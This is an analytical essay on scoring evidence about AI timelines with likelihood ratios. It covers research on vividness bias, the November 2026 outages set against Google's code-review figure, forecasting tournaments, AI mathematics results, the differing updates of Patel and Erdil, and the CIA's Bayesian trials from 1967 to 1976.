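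His explanation is mainly about memory. People remember concrete and personal things more easily, and what comes to mind easily has more influence on their conclusions. He advises analysts to give anecdotes little weight unless they know the cases are typical.

Missing evidence seems less informative than it is, because there is nothing to picture. Heuer describes an experiment in which people saw a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and estimated how often each was the cause. Some saw a version without several of the main branches, such as the ignition system. They should have added all the probability of the missing branches to "other problems", but they added only about half of it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

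Heuer therefore tells analysts to ask what evidence they would expect to see if a hypothesis were true, and whether the absence of that evidence is normal. For AI forecasts, this means recording the labs that have not replaced their researchers as well as the one that might.

Expertise may not help much. Douglas MacEachin, who ran the CIA's analysis directorate in the 1990s, wrote in the book's foreword that analysts too often fit new information into their existing model instead of using it to question that model.

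### Checking only one scenario

A likelihood ratio needs two likelihoods, but people often look for only one.

In *Pseudodiagnosticity* (1979), Doherty, Mynatt and colleagues asked people to imagine finding an old pot on the seabed and working out which of two islands it came from. They described six features of the pot, such as the shape of its handles. Each participant could then ask to see six of 12 percentages, which showed how common each feature was among the pots on each island.

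The sensible approach is to choose three features and ask about each on both islands, which gives three likelihood ratios. Most participants instead concentrated on the island they already thought more likely. A feature's percentage on one island is useless without its percentage on the other. If 80% of pots on the first island have curved handles, a curved handle favours that island by 8 to 1 if the figure for the second is 10%, but counts slightly against it if the figure is 95%.

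In *Diagnosticity and Pseudodiagnosticity* (1983), Beyth-Marom and Fischhoff found that people reasoned less poorly. Their participants imagined meeting a man at a party for professors and business executives, and learned that he belonged to a certain club. To judge whether he was a professor, most wanted to know the percentage of professors who belonged to the club, and fewer wanted the percentage of executives who did. More participants wanted both percentages when the question was whether he was a professor or an executive. Participants also made fairly good use of the second percentage when the experimenters gave it to them.

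A later experiment by Mynatt, Doherty and Dragan (1993) suggests that the tendency is still strong when the choice is very simple. Participants tried to work out whether a car was model X or model Y. They knew that it got more than 25 miles per gallon and had needed no major repairs, and that 65% of model X cars got more than 25 miles per gallon. They could ask for one more figure. Only 28% asked what percentage of model Y cars got more than 25 miles per gallon, while 59% asked what percentage of model X cars had needed no major repairs. When the question was which model to buy, about half asked for the fuel figure for model Y.

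None of these pots and cars was especially vivid, so the experiments do not show that vividness causes the mistake. But a vivid event could easily trigger it by bringing one scenario to mind before any other. Someone who sees grounded planes and thinks of runaway AI will probably ask how well the groundings fit that scenario, without asking how well they fit G.

### Strong evidence from a small sample

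In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, Griffin and Tversky (1992) distinguished how extreme evidence is from how reliable it is. In a letter of recommendation, the first is how warmly the writer praises the candidate, and the second is how credible the writer is. Griffin and Tversky argued that people respond mainly to the warmth and then adjust too little for the writer's credibility.

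They tested this on 35 students with a coin that lands on one side 60% of the time when somebody spins it. The students did not know whether the coin favoured heads or tails. They saw the results of 12 sets of spins and judged how probable it was that the coin favoured heads. Here are six of the sets:

| Heads | Tails | Correct probability | Students' median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 77% | 85% |
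| 6 | 3 | 77% | 67% |
| 10 | 7 | 77% | 60% |
| 5 | 0 | 88% | 93% |
| 11 | 6 | 88% | 65% |
| 19 | 14 | 88% | 60% |

Each head has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, or 1.8 decibans, and each tail cancels one head. Five heads in a row are therefore as strong evidence as 19 heads and 14 tails in 33 spins, at 8.8 decibans. The students responded as if the five heads were worth about 11 decibans and the 33 spins less than 2.

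The second error is much larger. These students slightly overrated the short, perfect run but almost ignored a long run with a modest majority. If forecasters are similar, their largest errors may come from underrating dull indicators, such as a gain of a few percentage points over thousands of tasks.

### The elusive vividness effect

Researchers have struggled to show that vividness itself has much effect. *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (Taylor and Thompson, 1982) reviewed experiments that gave people roughly the same information in a vivid or a dull form, such as colourful or plain language, reports with or without photographs, and video or print. Most of these experiments found no difference in people's judgements.

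Case histories had a stronger effect. Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett (1980) showed people a filmed interview with a prison guard who was either humane or brutal. The interview changed what they thought of prison guards in general, even if they had heard beforehand that the guard was not typical. Taylor and Thompson did not think such results established a vividness effect, because case histories differ from tables of statistics in other ways, and people may simply be bad at using statistics.

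Some experiments have found that vivid details affect people's judgments. Reyes, Thompson and Bower (1980) gave people arguments from a drunk-driving trial. In the dull version of one argument, the defendant knocked a bowl off a table at a party. In the vivid version, the bowl was full of guacamole, which splattered over a white shag carpet. The vivid details made no difference to verdicts that day, but two days later people leaned towards the side whose arguments had included them.

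Shedler and Manis (1986) had mock jurors decide whether a mother was fit to keep her son. All the jurors heard the same arguments, but with irrelevant details added to either the favourable or the unfavourable ones. For example, one favourable argument was that she made sure he brushed his teeth, and the vivid version added that he had a toothbrush shaped like Darth Vader. Jurors rated the mother 5.8 out of 10 when the favourable arguments had the details and 4.3 when the unfavourable ones did. They also remembered the vivid arguments better, but this difference in memory did not explain their ratings, which is a problem for Heuer's account.

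Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, have not settled the matter:

- Allen and Preiss (1997) found that statistics persuade people slightly better than stories do.
- Blondé and Girandola (2016) found that vivid messages have a small advantage over dull ones.
- Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts*, found that statistics generally win, but that anecdotes win when people are emotionally involved, as with a severe threat to their health.

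The last result is the most relevant to AI, where some possible outcomes are frightening. But these experiments mostly measure attitudes and intentions, and a change in someone's attitude to a vaccine can't be converted into decibans.

People may find the vividness effect so believable partly because they think it affects others. Collins, Taylor and colleagues (1988) found that vivid messages were no more persuasive to participants than dull ones, but participants expected the vivid messages to be more persuasive to other people.

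Heuer's claim is too strong. His articles date from 1978 to 1986, when the idea was popular and the main review of the evidence was new or not yet written. Someone who reads a vivid report and a dull one with equal care may well weigh both fairly.

Taylor and Thompson suggested that vividness might matter more when several things compete for attention. Most laboratory experiments remove this competition by giving participants one message and asking them to read it. Forecasters rarely work that way. A forecaster will hear about grounded planes without trying, but will learn how an AI lab reviews its code only by looking for it. If nobody looks up a dull indicator, it has no effect on forecasts, however large its likelihood ratio.

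### Why a detailed story seems confirmed

Detail can also make a story about the future seem more probable than it is. At a 1982 conference in Istanbul, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group to estimate the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would break off relations that year. The average estimate was 0.14% in the first group and 0.47% in the second (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983).

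An invasion and a break in relations together can't be more probable than a break in relations, because every future with both includes the break. But the invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

A similar thing can happen when an event matches a story about AI. Suppose someone has read a detailed version of F in which AI finds thousands of flaws in the world's software, engineers rush out patches, and banks and airports fail within days of each other. In the same story, AI does nearly all AI research by 2028. If banks and airports then fail in real life, the reader feels that the story is coming true.

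Suppose such a month of failures has a likelihood of 90% in the story, but 4% under G and under every other version of F. The failures favour the story over G by 22.5 to 1, or 13.5 decibans. That is strong evidence, and the reader's excitement is understandable. But if the story has only 1% of F's weight, the likelihood under F as a whole is

0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.04 ≈ 0.049

The likelihood ratio for F over G is therefore 0.049 / 0.04, or about 1.2. A forecaster who starts with a one-third probability of F should raise it to 38%. The probability of the story rises from 0.3% to 7%, so the story is still probably false.

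People are more tempted to score F by this one version when the event matches more of its details, although each extra detail should have lowered the version's prior probability.

### Grounded planes and a code review figure

The autumn of 2026 supplied a good pair of readings to compare. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, describe a week of failures in November:

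- **11 November:** Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed around the world.
- **13 November:** a fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years.
- **16 November:** a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase, and United Airlines had an outage of its own.
- **17 November:** Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) all reported problems.

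Many people thought of AI. The next day, there was news of panic buying, and Mathis (2026) published *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, a headline that assumes AI played a role. *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026), published on 3 December, questioned AI's role in its headline and discussed failures that were not attacks.

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or that anyone had attacked the systems. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix and said that AI and agents had not caused its outage. (Hackers did break into an unclassified CIA system, but that was a separate incident.)

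AI was indirectly connected. It had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many of the world's websites, and organisations were hurrying to fix them. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that some systems had failed to restart after being patched, and that this was what had happened at the NSA.

The other reading comes from Google's October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The finding that people remain involved in AI research is less vivid than a flight delay, and it starts on page 76 of the report, in section 3.4.2.3.

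This figure is almost a direct reading of the code-change indicator, taken 14 months early. If 88% of changes needed a person, about 12% did not, which is well below the 50% that would count as a positive reading at the end of 2027.

How probable was a share below 25% in October 2026? Here are some illustrative likelihoods for the versions of F and G from earlier:

| Scenario | Version | Weight | Likelihood of a share below 25% |
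|---|---|---|---|
| F | Coding first | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| F | Late surge | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| F | Cautious labs | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| G | Easy code | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| G | Hard code | 0.7 | 0.98 |

The coding-first version gets a range because it is the hardest to judge. If AI is going to master coding in 2027, the share might already be high in October 2026, or it might rise sharply the following spring. The average is between 0.54 and 0.79 under F and is 0.93 under G.

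For the outages, suppose a month like November 2026 had a 4% chance under G. Under F it might be more probable, because better AI finds more flaws and causes more hurried patching. It might also be less probable, because better AI could test the patches. A range of 3.2% to 5.2% seems reasonable. Side by side, the illustrative estimates are:

| | November outages | Google's 88% |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood under F | 3.2% to 5.2% | 54% to 79% |
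| Likelihood under G | 4% | 93% |
| Likelihood ratio, F to G | 0.8 to 1.3 | 0.58 to 0.85 |
| Weight in favour of F | −1.0 to +1.1 decibans | −2.4 to −0.7 decibans |
| Moves F from 33% to | 29% to 39% | 22% to 30% |

Neither reading is strong evidence. A low share in 2026 is quite compatible with F, which allows two more years for AI to take over the research. But Google's figure is evidence for G under every estimate in the range, while the outages could count slightly for either side. A forecaster would therefore have learned more about whether F was true from Google's figure on page 76 than from the outages.

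Anyone who counts the outages as evidence for F also has to count the months without them. A month with outages has a likelihood ratio of 1.3, which is 1.1 decibans for F. A month without them has a likelihood of 94.8% under F and 96% under G, which is about 0.05 decibans for G. It would take 21 quiet months to cancel one month with outages, and few people will have kept a record of the quiet months.

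### Striking numbers from the same company

Dull subjects can also produce striking claims. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% a year later. This rapid tripling is weaker evidence for F than it sounds, because human developers still review the code, and G also predicts that AI will write more and more of the code while people decide what it should write. If the figure had a likelihood of 0.8 under F and 0.7 under G, it would provide about 0.6 decibans of evidence for F over G.

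On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug the next models, which is compatible with people steering 88% of code changes. But the phrase "recursive self-improvement" brings to mind a machine that redesigns itself without people.

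Kavukcuoglu's remark about self-improvement is harder to reconcile with Google's other finding in October, that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. Perhaps things changed in the following weeks, or Kavukcuoglu counts any useful help from AI as self-improvement. The second explanation seems more likely, because the report measured a specific quantity, while an interview lets the speaker choose the words. A forecaster might count the interview as about 1 deciban of evidence in favour of F. A new figure for the share of code changes that need a person would be more informative than the remark or an argument about its meaning.

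Google's report still needs the same checks as any other company document. "Steer or contribute" is broad enough that a person who changes one line of a large program might count as contributing. Google might also want to seem in control of its AI when writing for regulators and ahead of its rivals when talking to journalists. If Google would have published a similar figure whether or not AI was doing most of the work, the ratio would be closer to 1 than the table suggests.

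### When a vivid event deserves its weight

Some vivid events are excellent evidence, and it would be a mistake to dismiss them as spectacle. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, people could hear the satellite's signal on the radio and watch part of its rocket cross the night sky. The launch was also some of the best public evidence of the decade, because the launcher was a modified intercontinental missile and the event would have been very hard to explain if the Soviet Union had lacked powerful long-range rockets.

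A forecaster who discounts every vivid event as a precaution introduces a new bias to correct one that, on the experimental evidence, might be small or absent. For example, if they halve the weight of every vivid event, a mass dismissal of researchers would raise F from one third to only 69%, instead of 91%.

Vivid details can also be a reason to believe a report. Bell and Loftus (1989), in *Trivial Persuasion in the Courtroom*, found that mock jurors were more inclined to believe a witness who remembered exactly which snacks a customer had bought. The snacks had nothing to do with the crime, but the jurors' inference was reasonable if people who pay attention tend to remember more. Details also give other people something to check. An employee who names the team that lost its jobs and the date of the meeting is easier to catch in a lie than one who speaks of "big changes", so the false-report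 rate should be lower. It won't be lower if the details are easy to invent and nobody can check them.

The November outages may be better evidence on a different question. Suppose the two rival scenarios are that AI-discovered flaws will make serious outages much more common, and that organisations will absorb the extra patching without much trouble. A month like November might have a likelihood of 12% under the first and 4% under the second, a ratio of 3. Most of that ratio would come from the failure of the NSA's internal network, which the public never saw but which Clayton explicitly blamed on patching. The grounding of flights was far more dramatic, but Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe it as a separate malfunction and give no sign that a patch caused it.

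The best protection is to score a plain description of each event. One member of a group can reduce the event to a sentence, such as "seven large organisations had unrelated technical failures within a week", and another can estimate how probable that is under each scenario. If the plain sentence gets a much lower score than the original news did, the group should look for what the sentence left out. Sometimes the missing detail is a fact that distinguishes the scenarios, and the higher score was right.

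## How far should the AI results of 2025 and 2026 have moved opinion?

If two groups recorded different probabilities for an event before it happened, dividing one by the other gives a likelihood ratio unaffected by hindsight. Without such forecasts, it is easy to decide afterwards that one side should have seen the event coming.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger and colleagues described, produced many such forecasts. It had 169 participants and 172 questions. By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts.

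### Four results that surprised both groups

AI did better than either group expected on three benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). In July 2025, AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. These are the probabilities each group had given to what happened:

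| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio, experts to superforecasters | Decibans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 | 5.4 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 | 5.7 |

(The institute published the percentages. The last two columns are simple arithmetic on them.)

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which is far too high because all four results depend on how quickly language models improved after 2022. The combined ratio depends on how much each group would have raised its other forecasts after seeing one result, which the tournament's forecasters were not asked to estimate.

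Each ratio compares two groups' expectations of AI progress over about three years. Someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to have the more accurate expectations should, after the Olympiad result alone, give the experts a 79% chance of having them. But the experts were not very accurate either, since they also thought a gold medal improbable. The result would favor a forecaster who had given it a 50% chance over the experts by a factor of 5.8, and over the superforecasters by a factor of 22.

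They had some warning. According to *AI forecasting two years in*, an earlier set of forecasts for MATH and MMLU had already proved much too low by mid-2022.

### Near-term accuracy and the year 2100

The experts in the tournament were also more worried than the superforecasters about what AI might do by 2100. The Olympiad result is evidence for their worries only to the extent that the risk depends on how fast AI improved in the early 2020s.

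Suppose someone puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 4% if the experts' picture of near-term progress is right, and at 2% if the superforecasters' picture is. The Olympiad result has a likelihood ratio of 3.7 in favor of the experts' picture, so it raises this person's probability for that picture from 50% to 79%. Their probability of catastrophe rises only from 3% to 3.6%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.2.

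The institute found that the most accurate participants did not share a view of the long-run risks. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So a good record on these 38 questions is little help in deciding whose view of 2100 to trust. This fits the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, where both camps expected very capable AI but disagreed about its consequences.

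But the test had limits. It pooled AI with climate, nuclear weapons and other subjects, and the experts' advantage on AI disappeared in the total. Overall, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. One reason is that experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, which didn't happen. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Many other questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or slow trends that continued. Individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that nothing would change, and good forecasters have little chance to stand out on questions where that rule is accurate.

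Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a gold medal by 2025 a probability below 8%, while Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. If the July result meets their conditions, it favours Yudkowsky's expectations by a factor of at least 2. Christiano's lower forecast in this bet did not commit him to a relaxed view of later developments. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November 2026 he was warning that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months.

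### Todd's forecasts

The next surprises were larger. Todd (2026) scores 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark on Newman's list, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

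The relevant likelihood is the probability Todd gave to a score of 94% or more. The result was well above the range he had given, so if he left a 10% chance of a score above that range, the likelihood was under 10%. Dividing 94 by 32 doesn't give a likelihood ratio, because both numbers are scores rather than probabilities.

He explains the miss by saying that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether AI progress would stay as fast as it had become in 2024 or return to its older, slower trend, so he often chose a number halfway between the two. Such a number can be a reasonable average and still be improbable under both scenarios, which is a good reason to record a separate forecast for each. He also underrated how quickly low scores can grow. On a steady trend, going from 10% to 20% can be as small a step as going from 2% to 4%.

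Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. A few people expected too much. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the very fast scenario they had helped to write. With more data, they later raised this to about 75%. The results that favour the tournament's experts over its superforecasters therefore also favour slower progress than *AI 2027* described.

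### A Millennium Prize problem

In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The AI had worked on it for 88 hours. Todd had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%, a forecast he now calls "woefully off".

He also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. To compare this with Todd's forecast, suppose the chance of success is the same every year. A 50% chance by 2054 then implies

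1 − 0.5^(3 / 29.5) ≈ 7%

by the end of 2027, since that is about 3 years into a wait of 29.5. This is the same as Todd's figure. So one of the most striking results in the history of AI has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between Todd, who had argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and a typical AI researcher, who had expected to wait decades for it. Both should have moved a long way, but the result doesn't show that either had the better picture.

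By October, AI had solved hundreds more open problems. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) describes a week in late November when an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory five hours apart.

### Does mathematics predict the rest of research?

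Here are two rival scenarios that could both follow from these results:

- **Spreading progress:** the abilities behind the proofs soon carry over to all research, including fields where experts need years to agree on whether an idea was any good.
- **Concentrated progress:** AI races ahead where a computer can check the answer, and lags elsewhere.

Mathematics is an unusually bad place to look for the difference. A computer can check a proof, so both scenarios predict that mathematics will be among the first fields to fall. The results are much better evidence against a third scenario, in which progress is slow everywhere. With invented numbers for a forecaster who had thought slow progress the most probable:

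| Scenario | Before | Likelihood of the 2026 mathematics | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 60% | 0.01 | 8% |
| Concentrated progress | 30% | 0.16 | 65% |
| Spreading progress | 10% | 0.20 | 27% |

The probability of spreading progress nearly triples, although its likelihood ratio against concentrated progress is only 1.25, or 1 deciban. It rises because the results almost rule out slow progress, whose lost probability goes to the other two scenarios. A forecaster who had already dismissed slow progress, and gave spreading progress 25% and concentrated progress 75%, would raise spreading progress only to 29%. How far someone should update therefore depends mostly on how likely they had thought slow progress was.

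Even the 1 deciban in favour of spreading progress is doubtful, because it doesn't account for the kind of mathematics AI produced. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that there is very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Suppose that, given all the proofs, the probability of at least one such discovery by the autumn was 0.3 under spreading progress and 0.05 under concentrated progress. The likelihood ratio for seeing none is then 0.7 / 0.95, or 1.3 decibans in favour of concentrated progress, which slightly more than cancels the 1 deciban for spreading progress.

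Todd's own errors point in the same direction. Of the five panel forecasts he scores, those for FrontierMath and a test of competitive programming were much too low. On the programming test, AI reached 53% a year before he expected it to reach 23%. Computers can check the answers on both tests. His forecasts for the length of software tasks, the share of work done with AI help and the revenue of AI companies all seem likely to end up inside his ranges. Concentrated progress would produce this pattern, but the pattern is a deciban or two of evidence at most, because it is easy to find one in five forecasts after the event and because companies would take time to adopt better AI under either scenario.

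### What would explain Patel's change of mind?

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel used to be a prominent doubter of short timelines. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) began its case with continuous learning. Earlier in 2026, Patel would still have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he now expects it by 2030, and that AI may match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years or even months.

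He gives no probabilities, so any ratio has to rest on a guess about what his words mean. If his probability of superintelligence by the end of 2030 rose from 20% to 70%, then

likelihood ratio = (0.7 / 0.3) / (0.2 / 0.8) = 2.33 / 0.25 ≈ 9

or 9.7 decibans. A cautious reading of his words, from 30% to 60%, gives a ratio of 3.5. A bold one, from 10% to 80%, gives 36.

Could the mathematics supply a ratio of 9? Take the forecaster in the table, and suppose the probability of superintelligence by 2030 is 2% with slow progress, 35% with concentrated progress and 90% with spreading progress. Before the results, the overall probability is

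0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 21%

Afterwards it is 47%, a ratio of about 3.4. That is a large update, but it falls well short of 70%. To get there, the forecaster would also have to raise the 35% to 70%, which means deciding that concentrated progress is probably enough.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, accepts that AI is advancing mainly where it can check its answers. He says that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and that a model able to solve Millennium Prize problems can't edit his videos. But he thinks AI research is also a field with checkable answers. A lab mostly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or models smarter, and it can find out by running an experiment, with little need for beautiful theory. Patel expects AI researchers to compress the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6 into a single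 year, and the resulting models to be good at nearly everything.

The weakest step is probably Patel's claim that AI research is checkable. One of his critics, Cindy Wu, objects that somebody first has to turn vague goals into measures that a model can't cheat, and that this is most of the work. Patel replies that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that training data has improved mainly through better filtering and synthetic data, which are jobs for machine-learning researchers. This is a good answer for the early stage of training, where the goal is to predict text, but it is less convincing for deciding which research is worth doing next.

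On this reconstruction, about half of Patel's 9.7 decibans come from the theorems. The rest come from an argument about AI research that he could have made before any of the theorems were proved, and from evidence that bears on that argument more directly than the theorems do. He cites METR's study of the acceleration at Anthropic, and Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

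Mowshowitz thinks that many people who changed their forecasts in November were making up for earlier failures to update, since the labs had been describing the same acceleration for months. This seems fair, because FrontierMath scores had passed Todd's forecast for the end of 2026 a year early. Anyone who had updated on each result as it came in would have needed a smaller change in November. Mowshowitz also worries that some people have now gone too far and treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

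### Why did Erdil move so little?

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has seen the same theorems, and his median date for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). In April 2025, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) put the full automation of remote work about 20 years away, and Erdil gave the date as 2045 on the Dwarkesh Podcast. In an earlier debate, *AI Timelines*, his median wait for AI able to do 99% of remote jobs was 40 years. His forecasts have shortened considerably, but most of the change came before the mathematical results of 2026.

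His dates can be turned into rough probabilities by again assuming a constant chance each year. A median of 2045, seen from April 2025, implies an 18% chance by the end of 2030. A median of 2040, seen from November 2026, implies 19%. The ratio is about 1.1. Erdil also gives a 10–20% chance that AI software will improve itself explosively within three years, which suggests that he puts extra weight on early dates. If his figure for 2030 is really 25%, the ratio is 1.5. (If "full automation" now includes physical work, he has moved further than this.)

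It takes only two changes to the earlier example to get such a small ratio:

| | Like Patel | Like Erdil |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, concentrated and spreading progress, before | 60%, 30%, 10% | 10%, 75%, 15% |
| Superintelligence by 2030 if progress is concentrated | 35%, later 70% | 5% |
| Superintelligence by 2030, before the results | 21% | 17% |
| After the results | 70% | 22% |

The forecaster in the right-hand column already expected AI to do very well at checkable problems, so the theorems rule out little of what this forecaster thought likely. This forecaster also doubts that concentrated progress leads anywhere dramatic, which matches the reason Erdil gives. He defines the crucial event as a feedback loop in which better AI makes far better use of a fixed stock of computing power, for long enough to produce perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He doesn't think the evidence justifies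 giving that a high probability. He may never have thought about mathematics in terms of these three scenarios, but on these numbers he could take it into account and still reach his conclusion.

Both columns use the same likelihoods for the mathematics. Two people with these views could agree about every theorem and still end up 48 percentage points apart, because they disagree about what follows if AI excels only where answers can be checked, and more theorems won't settle that disagreement.

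### A reading that would separate them

AI is almost certain to produce another famous proof in 2027 whether progress is spreading or concentrated, so one would do little to distinguish the two. Success at video games, which Patel proposes as a measure of general intelligence, would surprise neither him nor Erdil, who expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online games shop, by the end of 2027.

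Work that only experts can judge better separates the two scenarios. For example, historians might, in a blind comparison, rate original papers by AI at least as highly as recent papers from leading journals. If the likelihood of this happening by the end of 2027 is 0.5 under spreading progress and 0.08 under concentrated progress, a "yes" is 8 decibans of evidence for spreading progress and a "no" is 2.6 decibans for concentrated progress.

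A "no" would not refute Patel's forecast, however, because the forecast depends on AI being good at AI research, not history. To distinguish Patel's view from Erdil's, the reading has to be about the feedback loop. One candidate is whether, by the end of 2027, an outside evaluator finds that a leading lab gets at least three times as much progress per year from the same computing power as it did in 2026. METR's study of Anthropic comes fairly close, and somebody could repeat it with this question in mind, but they would need better access. invertedpassion (2026), in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, notes that Anthropic did not let METR share many important figures, and that the company, which is about to go public, benefits from appearing to accelerate.

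Suppose a "yes" has a likelihood of 0.5 if superintelligence arrives by 2030 and 0.1 if it doesn't. The ratio is 5 for a "yes" and 0.56 for a "no":

| Probability of superintelligence by 2030 | Now | After "yes" | After "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like Patel | 70% | 92% | 56% |
| Like Erdil | 22% | 58% | 14% |

Both forecasters would think superintelligence by 2030 more likely than not after a "yes". After a "no", the one like Patel would still think it slightly more likely than not.

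## Has scoring evidence with likelihood ratios helped analysts?

Working out how far Patel and Erdil had moved took some guesswork, because people rarely write down how probable they thought a result was under each view of the future. Some CIA analysts did so between 1967 and 1976, when they used likelihood ratios to track threats of war. This is probably the longest trial of the method in practical use.

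### Why let arithmetic do the summing?

The idea came from psychology experiments at the University of Michigan and elsewhere. Zlotnick's *A Theorem for Prediction* describes one in which students drew poker chips from a box. The chips were either 60% red and 40% blue or the other way round, so each red chip had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of the mostly red box. After 12 red chips and 8 blue ones, the odds should be about 5 to 1 that the box was mostly red. The students grew more confident as they drew more chips, but not as confident as the arithmetic justified.

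Another Michigan experiment was closer to intelligence work. Participants read about a series of events and judged how much more probable each event would be before each of five possible wars than in peacetime. They also gave overall odds. When their own ratios implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of a war, they typically gave 2 to 1, and when the ratios implied 19 to 1 in favour of peace, they gave about 6 to 1.

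Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, used such findings to argue that analysts should judge only the likelihood ratio for each new item of evidence and let a machine multiply it into the running odds, because people seem to be better at judging one item than at drawing a conclusion from all of them. Under this method, analysts also have less reason to defend an old conclusion, because they give an opinion about the hypotheses only at the start.

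The war experiment is weaker support than it looks, because the mismatch between the participants' ratios and their overall odds doesn't show which was wrong. If several events in the story were signs of the same thing, multiplying their ratios would count it more than once, and 2 to 1 might be closer to the truth than 19 to 1. The poker chip experiment avoids this problem because each draw is independent, and people did revise their odds too little there. But Augenblick and Rabin found that people who forecast real events tend to revise too much. Multiplying ratios could therefore make some forecasts worse if it pushes analysts further from their starting odds.

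### Replaying the Cuban missile crisis

In the summer of 1967, the CIA's Office of Current Intelligence tried the method on the months before the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. The office compared the hypothesis that the Soviet Union would soon ship strategic missiles to Cuba with the hypothesis that it would send more military aid but no strategic missiles. Zlotnick does not say how many analysts took part.

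The replay began in January 1962 with odds of 1 to 10 on the missiles. The Soviet Union had never sent such weapons abroad, and aerial photographs had not confirmed any of more than 200 reports of missiles in Cuba. Here are two of the items that the analysts scored:

| Evidence | Ratio, missiles to no missiles | Reliability | Weight for missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction between Cuba and the Soviet Union | 1 / 1.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 decibans |
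| Hints from Cubans that their position would be much stronger by September | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 decibans |

The reliability is the probability that the reports were accurate. The model raised the likelihood ratio to the power of the reliability, which is the same as multiplying the weight of evidence by the reliability. This shortcut is tolerable for weak evidence like this, but not for strong evidence. If an event could happen only if missiles were coming, its weight would be infinite, and the model would give infinite weight even to a report of it that was only 1% reliable.

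By mid-September, the odds on the missiles had risen to 1 to 3, consistent with the official estimate at the time that a missile shipment was unlikely. By the end of the first week of October, the odds were even. The evidence had added 5.2 decibans in the first eight and a half months and 4.8 in the next three weeks, which would have given anyone following the odds good reason to look harder at Cuba.

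But the people who chose the ratios in 1967 knew that the missiles had been real. Zlotnick wanted the ratios in such replays to reflect how analysts had read the evidence at the time, a sensible rule but hard to follow.

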